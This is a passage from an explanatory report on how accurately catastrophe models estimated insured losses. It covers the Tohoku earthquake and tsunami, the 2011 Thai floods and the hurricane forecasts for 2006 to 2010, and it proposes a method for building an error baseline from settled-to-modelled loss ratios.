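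However, a correct magnitude ceiling might not have changed many decisions in Japan. Japanese solvency rules used the 200-year earthquake loss, and an event that comes once in 1,100 years is much rarer than that. It would have added about 2.5 billion yen (2,750 billion divided by 1,100) to the average annual loss of the whole market. A global reinsurer had more reason to care, because similar ceilings on other trenches would together leave out a sizeable amount of risk.

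### A tsunami outside the models

Within days of the disaster, AIR said that its earthquake model for Japan did not account for tsunamis, PropertyCasualty360 reported. Robert Muir-Wood of RMS told the same outlet that some models had a fixed map of one tsunami's extent, but that catastrophe models generally left tsunamis out. He attributed this to the government's heavy spending on sea walls, which people trusted to stop the water, and to a focus on Tokyo Bay, where people did not expect a tsunami to be a serious problem.

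Trusting the sea walls made sense only if the magnitude ceiling was right. If no earthquake above 8.3 can happen and the walls can hold back its waves, the expected tsunami damage is close to zero, and leaving it out of a model makes almost no difference. When an earthquake exceeded the ceiling, both assumptions failed at once. Modellers had similarly trusted the New Orleans levees, although those broke before the water reached their tops.

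Scientists and engineers already used tsunami simulations widely, but according to Bevere and colleagues, insurers had never built them explicitly into their earthquake models, even after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. "In hindsight it should not have come as a surprise," Swiss Re's head of earthquake cover said in Green's *Swiss Re: 2011 Earthquakes Highlight Industry 'Blind Spots'* (2012). The official tsunami hazard zones were also too small, and Bolton said the water went far beyond them.

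The waves flooded about 525 square kilometres. RMS found that water at least three metres deep destroyed and washed away most low-rise buildings, because typical wooden houses floated off their foundations.

In a press release two weeks after the earthquake, AIR Worldwide (2011) estimated insured losses at 910 billion to 1,700 billion yen from shaking and fire, and 650 billion to 780 billion yen from the tsunami. At the midpoints, the tsunami caused 35% of the total. A model that estimated shaking and fire losses perfectly but left out the tsunami would therefore have had a settled-to-modelled ratio of about 1.55. The same calculation for Katrina, based on AIR's allowance for water damage, gave 1.20.

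Other sources disagree about the tsunami's share. Mahul and White, in *Earthquake Risk Insurance*, a World Bank note, put it at about 30% of total losses, while Bevere and colleagues attribute most of the economic losses to the tsunami. The two causes are hard to separate because the tsunami destroyed many buildings that the earthquake had already shaken. For insured losses, a share of about a third is plausible, because the Tokyo area has a lot of insured property and was damaged mainly by shaking.

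Nishihara and colleagues say that the industry's standard model for calculating earthquake risk under the solvency rules also could not account for tsunamis. Every insurer that used the model therefore left tsunami losses out of that calculation.

### Three firms' estimates and the government's share

The modellers could still run the earthquake through their programs by entering the location, depth and size of the rupture by hand. Two days after the earthquake, AIR Worldwide ran dozens of versions with magnitudes from 8.9 to 9.1, and its loss estimates ranged from 1,200 billion to 2,800 billion yen ($15 billion to $35 billion). The losses became extremely large if the simulated rupture extended south towards Tokyo. This first range excluded the tsunami, according to Berkowitz and Neligan, in *Japan quake insured loss may reach $25 billion*.

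On 25 March AIR published a new range of 1,500 billion to 2,500 billion yen ($20 billion to $30 billion), which included the tsunami. The estimate for shaking and fire had fallen by about a third as measurements of the ground motion became available, but the newly added tsunami loss offset the fall, so the midpoint was still 2,000 billion yen.

EQECAT's first estimate was the lowest of the three, at $12 billion to $25 billion, although it already included the tsunami and EQECAT's model had started with the highest magnitude ceiling. The estimate also covered cars, shipping and life insurance (Canadian Underwriter, 2011). EQECAT expected Japan's earthquake reinsurance pool to take $2 billion to $4 billion of the loss. The pool and the government together eventually bore about 720 billion yen of home claims, more than twice the top of that range. Almost two months after the earthquake, EQECAT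 raised its total to $22 billion to $39 billion (Artemis, *EQECAT raise Tohoku earthquake insured loss estimate*). The settled loss of $35 billion was 1.9 times the midpoint of the first range and 1.15 times the midpoint of the second.

The same $35 billion would make AIR's second estimate look too low by a factor of 1.4 and RMS's by 1.27. Both comparisons are unfair because AIR and RMS left out the part of home claims that the Japanese government pays, while Bevere and colleagues count losses before any reinsurance, including the government's. Their figure also excludes life insurance, which RMS's total includes.

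Exchange rates add a smaller distortion. Mahul and White put the settled insured loss at 2,750 billion yen, which is $33.1 billion at the rate on the day of the earthquake and $35.7 billion at the end of 2011. Comparing the figures in yen avoids the problem.

Subtracting the government's 555 billion yen leaves 2,195 billion yen for private insurers and co-operatives. Adding the 201 billion yen of life claims reported by April 2012 gives 2,396 billion yen, which is the right figure to compare with RMS's overall total.

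| Estimate | Range (billion yen) | Settled loss on the same basis | Ratio to midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR, 25 March, property | 1,500–2,500 | 2,195 | 1.10 |
| RMS, 11 April, property | 1,500–2,170 | 2,195 | 1.20 |
| RMS, 11 April, property and life | 1,750–2,840 | 2,396 | 1.04 |

A pooled baseline should use the property ratios, 1.10 and 1.20. AIR's estimate left out business interruption, demand surge and cars, all of which the settled loss may include, so its error on property damage was probably even smaller. In a webcast after the earthquake, Guin said that the model had done "extremely well" (PropertyCasualty360). That is a fair judgement of the post-event estimate, but not of the simulated catalogue.

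By the time they published, both firms also had recordings of the shaking from more than 380 stations and satellite images showing how far the water had reached. RMS used insurers' early loss estimates as well, so its result was partly a summary of what insurers already knew.

As with Katrina, AIR's model excluded the earthquake that happened, but its national loss curve included an equally expensive one in a richer place. AIR Worldwide's *Tohoku Earthquake* estimated that a repeat of the 1923 Great Kanto earthquake, which devastated Tokyo, would cost insurers $35 billion.

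Low insurance coverage also kept the insured loss within the range insurers had seen before. Insurers paid only 16% of the direct economic loss, compared with 80% after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. If they had covered 80% of Tohoku's 16,900 billion yen of damage, the insured loss would have been about 13,500 billion yen, nearly five times the actual figure.

### Errors that offset each other

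RMS estimated the total loss much more accurately than its parts. Tabucchi and Grossi compare the April 2011 estimates with the losses reported a year later.

| Type of insurance | RMS estimate (billion yen) | Reported by April 2012 | Ratio to midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, excluding the government's share | 330–460 | 670 | 1.70 |
| Co-operatives | 540–710 | 890 | 1.42 |
| Life | 250–670 | 201 | 0.44 |
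| Sum of the three | 1,120–1,840 | 1,761 | 1.19 |

All three reported losses fell outside RMS's estimated ranges, but their sum fell inside the combined range. Losses for homes and co-operatives, which RMS underestimated, were 540 billion yen above the midpoints of its ranges, and its overestimate for life insurance offset 259 billion of that. The two errors are unrelated, so there is no reason to expect them to offset each other in the next earthquake.

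The ratio for homes still understates the error in the damage estimate, because the government paid part of the excess claims. Under Japan's scheme, an insurer-owned reinsurance company pays the first 115 billion yen of home claims. Above that, insurers and the government split the cost equally until losses become much larger. RMS's range of 330 billion to 460 billion yen implies total home claims of 545 billion to 805 billion, since each yen of insurers' losses above the first 115 billion represents two yen of claims. Actual claims were 1,224 billion, or 1.8 times the midpoint of the implied range.

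Because these policies pay in steps, a small error in estimated damage can become a large error in estimated claims. A policy pays 5% of the insured amount for damage of 3% to 20% of the house's value, half for damage of 20% to 50%, and all of it for damage above 50%. A policy for 10 million yen therefore pays 500,000 yen for 19% damage and 5 million yen for 21%. A damage function that slightly underestimates damage can put thousands of houses in too low a payment band.

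Guin said that claims data after the earthquake had shown wooden buildings to be more vulnerable than AIR had thought, and most Japanese homes are wooden. Tabucchi and Grossi concluded instead that RMS needed to review its estimates of how much property was insured. Underestimating either vulnerability or insured property would make modelled home losses too low, and the two effects cannot be separated using the published totals.

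To estimate life insurance losses, RMS had to guess how many people had died and how much cover they had. On 10 April 2011 the authorities counted more than 13,000 dead and about 14,600 missing. A year later the combined total had fallen by about a third, to roughly 18,900. With that lower toll, the midpoint of RMS's estimate would have been about 315 billion yen instead of 460 billion. The rest of the overestimate suggests that the victims had less cover than RMS assumed, even though RMS knew that life cover falls rapidly with age and that most of the victims were over 60.

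Commercial losses are harder to check because it is unclear what the reported figure covers. Mahul and White attribute about 613 billion yen to commercial and industrial insurance, close to the midpoint of RMS's range of 460 billion to 750 billion. But if their figure also includes ships, railways and aircraft, which RMS estimated separately, the right comparison is 630 billion to 1,000 billion, and RMS's estimate was too high. This second overestimate would have brought RMS's total closer to the actual loss.

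Home claims grew very little after the first year. *Key figures related to insurance claims due to earthquakes* gives 1,279.5 billion yen as of March 2018, 4.5% above the April 2012 figure. The insurers' association had used aerial and satellite photographs to declare whole areas total losses, and claims were paid in simple steps, which left less to dispute than in American claims. Tohoku's home insurance total is therefore one of the most reliable settled losses in the record.

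### Car makers, chip makers and their suppliers

Contingent business interruption is the income that an undamaged business loses when a disaster hits its supplier or customer. It was among the most uncertain parts of the Tohoku loss because factories far from Japan depended on parts made near the Japan Trench.

General Motors temporarily closed a truck plant in Louisiana because it could not get enough Japanese parts. Toyota announced closures of all its North American factories. Volvo got about a tenth of its parts from 33 Japanese suppliers, seven of them in the disaster area. RMS reported that Japan was the only source of certain batteries and flash memory chips. It also reported that the country's clean rooms, the dust-free spaces where electronics are made, were especially vulnerable to shaking. The machines inside may need careful realignment even when the building looks sound. Rolling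 power cuts also stopped some factories that had little damage.

RMS explained that some policies cover losses from an interruption at any supplier, while others cover only suppliers listed by name. Most start to pay only after a waiting period, such as 14 days. Suppose a car plant loses $2 million a day while it is closed because a chip factory has stopped. If its policy lists suppliers by name and omits the chip factory, the insurer pays nothing. If the policy covers the factory and has a 14-day waiting period, the insurer pays for six days of a 20-day closure, or $12 million, and 16 days of a 30-day closure, or $32 million. A 50% longer closure therefore costs the insurer 2.7 times as much.

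To model this loss, an insurer would need to know where each client's suppliers are, which parts have no substitute, how much stock the client holds and how quickly the supplier can reopen. Exposure data contain none of this. The record for a truck plant in Louisiana gives its address, construction and value, so a model will include the plant in a Louisiana hurricane but not in a Japanese earthquake that cuts off its parts. A policy that covers all suppliers need not list them, and the client may not know the whole chain, because its suppliers have suppliers of their own.

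RMS allowed for these claims in its commercial range and called them the most uncertain part of that range. It expected losses to be substantial if most industry in the region stayed shut through June, and limited if production restarted soon. It also expected most of the claims to arise outside Japan.

Nobody can say how accurate that allowance was. Masaaki Nagamura writes in Courbage and Stahel's *Extreme events and insurance* (2012) that no statistics exist on the industry's losses from these individually negotiated policies. Totals compiled from Japanese insurers may also omit claims paid in the United States or Europe. A loss missing from both the modelled and settled figures does not change the ratio between them, so a ratio near 1 is not evidence that the modeller estimated supplier losses correctly.

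### The Thai floods of 2011

Monsoon rain flooded about 30,000 square kilometres of Thailand between July and November 2011, including industrial estates along the Chao Phraya river, and hit some of the manufacturers already affected by the earthquake. Bevere and colleagues report that several Japanese companies had moved production to Thailand after the March earthquake. The move made them less dependent on their Japanese sites but increased their exposure to the floods.

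Estimates of the insured loss rose over time.

| Source | Estimate | Ratio of latest figure to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bevere and colleagues, February 2012 | $12bn | 1.7 |
| Standard & Poor's, early 2012 | $16bn–$18bn | 1.2 |
| Swiss Re, 2026 | about $20bn | 1.0 |

Swiss Re's *From peril to system* (2026) gives the latest figure. It still gives Tohoku's loss as $35 billion, which suggests that the increase for Thailand is not an adjustment for inflation. The early figures were low partly because loss adjusters could not begin visiting the sites until mid-December, and even then had only limited access.

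Insurers had charged very little for flood risk. The standard all-risk policy for industrial property included flood cover, and premiums for those policies in Thailand totalled only $370 million in 2011. At that rate, a $20 billion loss would equal 54 years of premiums, before any other claims or expenses. Yet the rainfall was only the highest in about 50 years, and Thailand was known to flood.

Affected properties lost half or more of their insured value on average, compared with about 15% in other floods around the world, for several reasons. Managers of the large dams had held back water for the dry season, as they normally did, and then had to release large amounts when the reservoirs filled. Builders had designed the industrial estates' flood defences for average floods. The water was more than three metres deep in many places, and many sites stayed flooded for more than two months.

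Insurers could have foreseen most of this loss, which was physical damage and interrupted business at the flooded factories. They had the addresses of many large factories, and a map of the river's flood plain would have shown that a single flood could reach many of them. Only the losses of customers abroad, such as computer makers that could not get hard drives, were harder to foresee, because these customers depended on suppliers that insurers could not see.

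The settled-to-modelled ratio cannot be calculated for events like the Thai floods, which had no modelled loss. An insurer that relied on an average of these ratios would therefore leave out a $20 billion loss. A baseline should separately list losses that had no modelled figure, with their size and their share of all large losses.

### What the models cover in 2026

Modellers have corrected the exclusions that Tohoku exposed in earthquake models. AIR's July 2013 update for Japan simulated tsunamis and estimated their probabilities. It also simulated soil liquefaction, in which shaking makes wet ground behave somewhat like a liquid. EQECAT considered maximum magnitudes of 9 or more for plate boundaries like the one off Tohoku worldwide. Swiss Re built its own tsunami model and wrote that it could replicate the 2011 disaster very closely, as a model built after the event should. In 2026 Swiss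 Re said that catastrophe models now allow several connected parts of a major fault to break at once, including off Tohoku.

Modellers still have to set a limit somewhere, so AIR Worldwide (2016) added Extreme Disaster Scenarios to its new models. These events are scientifically plausible but may be missing from the simulated catalogue, and AIR attaches no probability to them. One is a rupture of four segments of the Nankai Trough, off southern Japan, which AIR estimated would cost insurers 25 trillion yen, about nine times the Tohoku loss. An insurer can use the scenario to check whether it would survive such a loss, but not to set a price, because calculating the average annual loss requires a probability.

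The models also handle clusters of earthquakes poorly, because their event rates are long-term averages. In Green's report, Swiss Re's earthquake head said that models are "out of their comfort zone" in the months and years after a large earthquake. Early in 2012, in response to Tohoku, RMS gave clients factors to adjust short-term risk in its Japanese model, before Japan's main reinsurance renewals on 1 April.

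Progress on supplier losses is much less clear. Swiss Re's 2026 article lists the modelling of tsunamis and joint ruptures, better monitoring and richer damage data among the improvements since 2011. For connected losses, such as those that spread through supply chains, Swiss Re recommends testing severe scenarios and holding capital for surprises. It also says the industry still organises its work by type of peril, even though power, telecommunications, transport and water fail together.

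An insurer that cannot model a supplier loss can still limit it by contract. After the Thai floods, insurers in Thailand began to cap flood cover, in some cases at 20% of the insured amount. The same approach works for contingent business interruption cover. An insurer with 200 such policies, each limited to $25 million, cannot lose more than $5 billion on them in one event. That figure doesn't measure how likely the loss is, and it is probably far too high for any single disaster, but the insurer can calculate it from its own contracts without knowing where the suppliers are.

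## Forecasts that were too high: hurricane models for 2006 to 2010

The best-documented overestimate dates from 2006, when the three main modelling firms issued hurricane models for 2006 to 2010 that put average yearly losses 35% to 40% above the long-term mean. Insurers then lost $15.2 billion over the five years, less than a third of what the long-term mean implied. Inquiries follow disasters rather than quiet hurricane seasons, so a baseline built only from disasters such as Andrew, Katrina and Tohoku would wrongly suggest that models always err on the low side.

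### The case for a five-year view

Until then, modellers had based hurricane frequencies on the record since about 1900, which gives an average of 1.7 US landfalls a year. The Atlantic has busy and quiet phases that last for decades. Kistler (2011) argues in *RMS Version 2011 Atlantic Hurricane Models Update* that a long-term average will therefore be too low in a busy phase and too high in a quiet one. The Atlantic had been busy since 1995, and the 2004 and 2005 seasons, which included Katrina, cost insurers more than $80 billion.

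There was less evidence that a busier Atlantic meant more damage in the United States. RMS's own researchers Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat acknowledged in *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period* that from 1995 to 2003 the increase in intense storms at sea had not led to more major landfalls (Category 3 or above). That changed only in 2004 and 2005, so a forecast of more landfalls relied heavily on two seasons.

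### Four scientists and a sea-temperature forecast

RMS got its rates by expert elicitation, a method common in earthquake work for collecting specialists' judgements where data are scarce. In October 2005 it brought together four scientists, Jim Elsner, Kerry Emanuel, Tom Knutson and Mark Saunders, and asked them how many hurricanes to expect in the Atlantic and on the US coast over the next five years. Boissonnade and colleagues summarise the answer as about 20% more Category 1 and 2 landfalls and about 35% more major hurricane landfalls than the long-term average.

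The newspaper investigation *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) describes the meeting as much less rigorous than RMS suggested. The scientists produced four different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. This raised the expected number of major landfalls by 43%, from 0.63 a year to 0.90. "We were just winging it," Elsner said. By 2010 Emanuel questioned whether anyone could make a credible five-year prediction of major hurricanes, though Knutson said he would give the same assessment again.

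RMS's Robert Muir-Wood told Insurance Journal that the four disagreed about the causes of the busy period but all agreed that the rates should be higher. Their agreement is weak evidence because, according to St. John, all four already believed that hurricane activity was rising.

RMS researchers were also developing a statistical method, described by Jewson, Binter and colleagues, in *Predicting basin and landfalling hurricane numbers from sea surface temperature*. It has three steps:

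1. Forecast the summer sea temperature in the part of the tropical Atlantic where most hurricanes form.
2. Convert the temperature into a number of Atlantic hurricanes. In past data, each extra degree Celsius went with 4.0 to 5.5 more hurricanes a year.
3. Multiply by 0.254, the share of Atlantic hurricanes that struck the United States from 1950 to 2005.

The researchers' six versions of the calculation gave 2.04 to 2.52 US hurricane landfalls a year for 2006 to 2010. The top figure is about 9.9 Atlantic hurricanes a year times 0.254, the share expected to reach the United States. The third step assumes that this share stays the same regardless of ocean conditions. Sea temperature also explained only 29% to 44% of the year-to-year variation in Atlantic hurricanes.

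AIR also started from a five-year forecast of sea temperatures, which it linked statistically to the risk in each region. Its first model raised average losses by 40%. Clark reported in a review for the Society of Actuaries (2009) that Emanuel and Elsner, two of the four scientists behind RMS's rates, had also reviewed AIR's method. The similar results from the two firms were therefore not fully independent.

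In 2007 AIR dropped the temperature forecast. Its new catalogue described an average year with a warm Atlantic, based on the warm years since 1900, and the increase in losses fell to 16%. AIR Worldwide (2010) explained that nobody could be certain the ocean would stay warm, and that other influences, such as the Pacific's El Niño cycle, can counteract a warm Atlantic, as they did in 2009. EQECAT kept its increase at 35% to 37%.

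Insurers and rating agencies acted on the higher rates before RMS had released the finished model. In December 2005 the rating agency A.M. Best said it would use the five-year view to test whether insurers could survive two 100-year hurricanes in a row. According to St. John, this required $82 billion in extra capital across the industry. State Farm raised its estimate of potential hurricane losses in Florida by $1.5 billion and raised its prices there by 47%. Prices would have risen after Katrina anyway, as St. John says, but the new rates gave insurers a specific figure to justify the increases.

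The Florida Commission's reviewers objected to how RMS had chosen its scientists and to how few it had invited. RMS withdrew the model when it learned that the reviewers planned to reject it.

### Clark's comparison

The firms published increases in average loss, not annual dollar forecasts, so Clark derived the forecasts herself. She took $10 billion as the long-term average annual loss and raised it by each firm's increase. For RMS, a 40% increase gives $14 billion a year, or $42 billion over three years. She compared the results with PCS totals. The five-year figures come from her final report, as summarised in Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co*.

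| | Long-term mean | Actual | AIR | EQECAT | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic hurricanes, 2006–2008 | 17.7 | 19 | 22.0 | 24.1 | 25.2 |
| US landfalls, 2006–2008 | 5.1 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Insured losses, 2006–2008 | $30bn | $13.3bn | $37.2bn | $40.8bn | $42.0bn |
| Insured losses, 2006–2010 | $50bn | $15.2bn | $60.4bn | $68.2bn | $67.2bn |
| Actual divided by modelled, 2006–2010 | 0.30 | | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

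EQECAT's forecast had the largest overshoot, at $53 billion. A model using the long-term mean would have been $34.8 billion too high, so EQECAT's near-term adjustment accounts for only the remaining $18.2 billion, about a third. A baseline that uses these figures should therefore include the ratio for the long-term mean (0.30) beside the ratios for the near-term models.

In the first three years, 25% fewer hurricanes formed than in the RMS column, the share of them that reached the United States was 26% lower, and each landfall cost 43% less. The three shortfalls multiply to give a loss 68% below the forecast. The forecasters were right that the Atlantic would be somewhat busier than average. The mismatch between Atlantic activity and US damage grew in 2010, when no hurricane struck the United States during one of the busiest seasons on record.

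Clark had an interest in the result because by then she ran a rival consultancy, and one of the models she criticised dated from her time at AIR. But she had already been sceptical in 2005, when she told St. John that she had urged A.M. Best to reconsider requiring the five-year view, and her arithmetic is easy to check.

Clark's method overstates the forecast number of storms because it applies each firm's increase in losses to the number of landfalls. Part of that increase came from stronger storms, as she acknowledged. Her method gives 2.4 landfalls a year for RMS. St. John reports that RMS's model implied at least 11 landfalls over the five years, or at least 2.2 a year. Applying RMS's published increases of 20% and 35% to the historical rates gives about 2.1.

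### An average rate or a prediction

The firms replied that Clark had misunderstood what their models were for. RMS told PropertyCasualty360 that the models give "probabilistic estimates of the annual average number of landfalls", which should hold on average over many five-year periods. EQECAT called its model a representation of risk, and AIR said that neither of its catalogues was designed to forecast coming seasons.

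They were right that one quiet period can't show that an average is wrong. A single hurricane could have reversed Clark's finding, since she had estimated that a storm like Andrew would cost about $60 billion if it hit Miami. But a rate set for 2006 to 2010 applies to only one five-year period, so nobody can test it by averaging results over many periods. AIR's reply also described its 2007 catalogue, not the 2006 model that used a five-year temperature forecast.

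EQECAT added that the result depends on the starting year. Hurricane losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010, but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010. The longer period is a fair check of a long-term model but not of the near-term forecasts, because the firms made those forecasts in response to the losses of 2004 and 2005.

Counting landfalls gives a better test than adding up dollars, because one expensive storm cannot dominate the result. If hurricanes arrive independently at a constant average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the chance of exactly k landfalls is:

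P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

With 7.2 landfalls expected over three years, the chance of four or fewer is about 16%, the sum of 0.1% for zero, 0.5% for one, 1.9% for two, 4.6% for three and 8.4% for four. The table shows the same calculation for the other rates. Four hurricanes struck the United States from 2006 to 2008, and none in the next two years.

| Period | Rate used | Expected landfalls | Chance of four or fewer |
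|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | RMS, as Clark derived it | 7.2 | 16% |
| 2006–2008 | RMS, as St. John reported it | 6.6 | 21% |
| 2006–2008 | Long-term mean | 5.1 | 42% |
| 2006–2010 | RMS, as St. John reported it | 11.0 | 1.5% |
| 2006–2010 | Long-term mean | 8.5 | 7% |

After three years, the data were weak evidence against RMS's forecast. Four landfalls in that time were about twice as likely under the long-term mean as under the rate that Clark derived. Four landfalls in five years were about four times as likely, so someone who began with equal odds on the two views should have moved to about four to one in favour of the long-term mean. The 1.5% overstates the evidence against RMS because the same data fit the long-term mean poorly too.

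No major hurricane struck the United States in those five years. The chance of that was 1.1% at RMS's rate of 0.90 a year and 4.3% at the long-term rate of 0.63, so the result again favours the long-term rate by about four to one. It comes from the same quiet seasons, so it is not separate evidence.

The Poisson calculation would exaggerate the evidence if hurricanes cluster more than it assumes. Jewson and colleagues tried a distribution that allows for extra variation in Atlantic hurricane numbers and found no significant improvement, so any exaggeration is probably small.

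Five years is too short to distinguish rates of 1.7 and 2.2 landfalls a year. The expected counts differ by 2.5 storms over that period, while the count typically varies by about 2.9 through chance. The difference reaches twice the chance variation only after about 27 years. This supports the argument of Roger Pielke, a political scientist who took part in a later RMS elicitation, that it would take decades to tell whether a successful forecast reflected skill or luck. Pielke (2010), in *82 billion prediction*, cites the earlier paper in which he made this argument.

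### From elicitation to weighted models

In 2008 RMS changed its method and asked seven experts to rank 39 statistical models of hurricane activity by each distributing 30 counters among them. Pielke later replaced the experts' choices with a random number generator and got almost the same forecast. This implies that RMS had largely determined the result when it chose the 39 models.

The new forecast cut the rate of major landfalls from 0.9 a year to 0.8. This 11% cut removed more than a third of the increase over the long-term average. A reinsurance broker told St. John that many firms had adopted the higher rates quickly and then disregarded the reduction. The error in the figures insurers use can therefore be larger than the model's error.

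By late 2010 RMS had stopped using expert elicitation and begun weighting models by how well each would have predicted past landfalls. It tested nine models on every five-year period from 1950 to 2010, leaving out the data for the period being predicted, and gave a point to the best model each time (Nielsen 2013, *Uncertainty in Hurricane Frequency*). This is more objective than elicitation, but those 61 years contain only 12 non-overlapping five-year periods, which is few for ranking nine models. The 2013 version added four more models and no longer assumed that a fixed share of Atlantic hurricanes reaches the United States.

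The forecasts have tended to follow recent seasons. After four years with few major hurricanes in the Atlantic, the forecast for 2017 to 2021 fell below the long-term rate for the first time, by 1% for all landfalls and 6% for major ones, according to RMS (2017). The 2017 season was then one of the costliest on record.

RMS's *Impact of the 2017 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* (2018) defended the forecast, noting that warm seas still made the most extreme US losses more likely than under the long-term rate. RMS also tested how the 2018 season would affect its next forecast, and found that a quiet season would keep it below the long-term average but one major US landfall would push it slightly above. A forecast that a single storm can change this much depends largely on recent luck. Waters reports in *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21* that the forecast for 2021 to 2025 rose in every Atlantic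 region after the busy seasons of 2019 and 2020.

### Hurricane rates in 2025 and 2026

Moody's, which now owns RMS, still offers both long-term rates, based on the historical average, and medium-term rates, based on the five-year forecast. The hurricane model it released in May 2025 updated both, according to Neal's *Discover what's coming up in Version 25*. Some states require insurers to use the historical average when they file home insurance prices, so insurers there still need the long-term rates. Those rules do not control reinsurers' prices, so reinsurers can use the five-year forecast.

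Verisk, AIR's successor, previously sold a standard catalogue based on all years since 1900 and an alternative based only on warm years. Verisk (2026) announced a model that replaces these with one "near-present" view, available from June 2026, which reflects both global warming and natural variation in the Atlantic. Verisk's *US Tropical Cyclone Model* covers a range of sea temperatures and El Niño conditions, so users can examine how their losses change with each.

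Verisk's new view doesn't rely on a five-year forecast of the ocean, but it is harder to test because it isn't tied to a specific period whose landfalls can be counted. The RMS forecast for 2021 to 2025 covers five completed seasons, so anyone with its published landfall rate can repeat the Poisson calculation.

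## Turning the record into an error baseline

An error baseline is the typical size and direction of the error in past estimates of some kind. It helps readers decide how much to trust a new estimate. A baseline built on one or two remembered events depends heavily on which ones they are. Someone who looked only at Katrina would conclude that modellers' first estimates are less than half the true loss, while someone who looked only at the forecasts for 2006 to 2010 would conclude that models predict four times too much.

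### The procedure

1. Write down a rule for choosing events before looking at any errors.
2. For each event, record each firm's first and last post-event estimates, with their dates.
3. Find a settled loss that covers the same things, and record its date too.
4. Divide the settled loss by the midpoint of each estimate.
5. Average the logarithms of these ratios, first across the firms for each event and then across events, and convert the result back to a ratio.
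6. Count how often the settled loss fell inside the published range.

Including only events with large settled losses biases the baseline toward underestimates. Suppose a modeller estimates $8 billion for one storm, which settles at $12 billion, and $12 billion for another, which settles at $8 billion. A rule that includes only events with settled losses above $10 billion keeps the underestimate and drops the overestimate. A fair rule includes an event if either the estimate or the settled loss passes the threshold.

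Averaging the logarithms of the ratios, rather than the ratios themselves, gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates of the same factor. If one loss is twice its estimate and another is half its estimate, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which makes the estimates look too low overall. The logarithms, 0.69 and −0.69, average to zero, which converts back to a ratio of 1.

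That average measures bias, and a firm can be unbiased and still miss badly every time. A baseline therefore also needs the size of the typical miss, found by dropping the minus signs before averaging. In this example, it is a factor of 2.

Averaging the errors within each event first prevents a single disaster from counting several times. Firms that estimate the same storm use much the same wind measurements and damage reports, so their errors tend to be correlated.

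### Andrew, Katrina and Tohoku

These are the ratios for the first estimates of the three best-known disasters. For Tohoku, AIR's figure is the first one that included the tsunami.

| Event | Ratio for each firm's first estimate | Event average | Ranges that contained the settled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew, 1992 | AIR 1.2 | 1.2 | No range |
| Katrina, 2005 | AIR 2.2, RMS 2.3, EQECAT 3.3 | 2.6 | 0 of 3 |
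| Tohoku, 2011 | AIR 1.1, RMS 1.2, EQECAT 1.9 | 1.4 | 1 of 3 |
| Average | | 1.6 | 1 of 6 |

All seven estimates were too low, so the bias and the typical miss are the same, a factor of 1.6. Counting each estimate separately would raise that factor to 1.75, because three of the seven are for Katrina.

Later estimates were better, with ratios of 1.6 (AIR) and 0.8 (RMS) for Katrina and 1.15 (EQECAT) for Tohoku.

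The factor of 1.6 is too pessimistic as a general baseline, because these disasters became famous partly for costing far more than people expected.

### Two studies by reinsurance brokers

The reinsurance broker JLT Re compared modellers' estimates with losses for significant Atlantic hurricanes since 2004, about 15 events according to Lerner's *USA: Gaps in catastrophe risk modeling point to path forward*. JLT Re found that models had done fairly well on wind storms with moderate losses, wherever they came ashore, but poorly on Katrina, Hurricane Ike (Texas, 2008) and Hurricane Sandy (the New York area, 2012), according to Actuarial Post's *Performance of industry loss estimates under the microscope*. Non-modelled losses made up a significant share of the total, and possibly most of it, in each of these three storms.

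JLT Re's head of analytics, David Flandro, saw an "overriding trend towards significant loss underestimation" in all years except 2017. He also said that estimates did not obviously narrow or become more accurate as a storm went on (Artemis' *Risk models challenged in estimating complex hurricanes losses*). JLT Re still concluded that accuracy had improved over time.

Sandy shows that judgments of a model can depend on when the firm published its estimate and which losses it counted. RMS issued only one estimate, $20 billion to $25 billion, two weeks after landfall. Its chief executive, Hemant Shah, argued that there was little benefit in rushing. The PCS figure of $18.75 billion gives a ratio of 0.83. Adding federal flood programme payments brings the total to $30 billion, according to a table by the Insurance Information Institute and the broker Aon, reproduced by the National Hurricane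 Survival Initiative. That total gives a ratio of 1.33. The error was at most a third on either count, although JLT Re lists Sandy among the models' failures.

Imelda Powers, an adviser to Guy Carpenter, another broker, looked beyond hurricanes in her 2019 series *Do Real-Time Event Loss Estimates Inform Model Fitness?* She found more underestimates than overestimates worldwide. Some of the underestimates came from perils or types of property that the models left out, and some from models whose range of events was too narrow, as with the magnitude at Tohoku. But she thought "more persistent and fundamental forces" were behind the bias.

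Firms usually release their loss tools within a week or two of a disaster, when measurements of wind or shaking are sparse and conflicting. Survey teams cannot enter every site, and they miss damage behind intact walls. A firm may also offer clients the closest match from its catalogue of simulated events, but that match can be quite different from the real event. Guy Carpenter concluded that model updates cannot remove these problems, so an underestimate can come from the early data rather than the model.

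The recorded wind speed can change later. Six months after Hurricane Michael struck Florida in 2018, the National Hurricane Center raised its landfall wind from 155 to 160 miles an hour. Guy Carpenter therefore advises against blaming a model for an error on one storm unless similar errors recur. The reasoning is sound, although Guy Carpenter sells its own model tests and so benefits when clients believe simple comparisons are not enough.

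### Nine disasters since 2017

The broader sample below includes disasters from 2017 onwards for which at least two of three firms published an estimate and either an estimate or the later loss reached $10 billion. The firms are AIR (now Verisk), RMS (now Moody's) and Clark's later firm, Karen Clark & Company (KCC). The sample excludes the data firm CoreLogic because its estimates cover different losses. For example, its estimate for Hurricane Ian included federal flood claims and excluded demand surge.

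Most estimates for the 2017 disasters come from Willis Towers Watson's *State of the Reinsurance Market* (2018). Each ratio is the later loss divided by the midpoint of the firm's first estimate.

| Event | Later loss | AIR or Verisk | RMS or Moody's | KCC | Event average | Ranges that contained the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Harvey, 2017 | $17.1bn ($30.0bn for RMS) | 1.71 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1 of 1 |
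| Hurricane Irma, 2017 | $26.5bn | 0.88 | | 1.06 | 0.97 | 1 of 1 |
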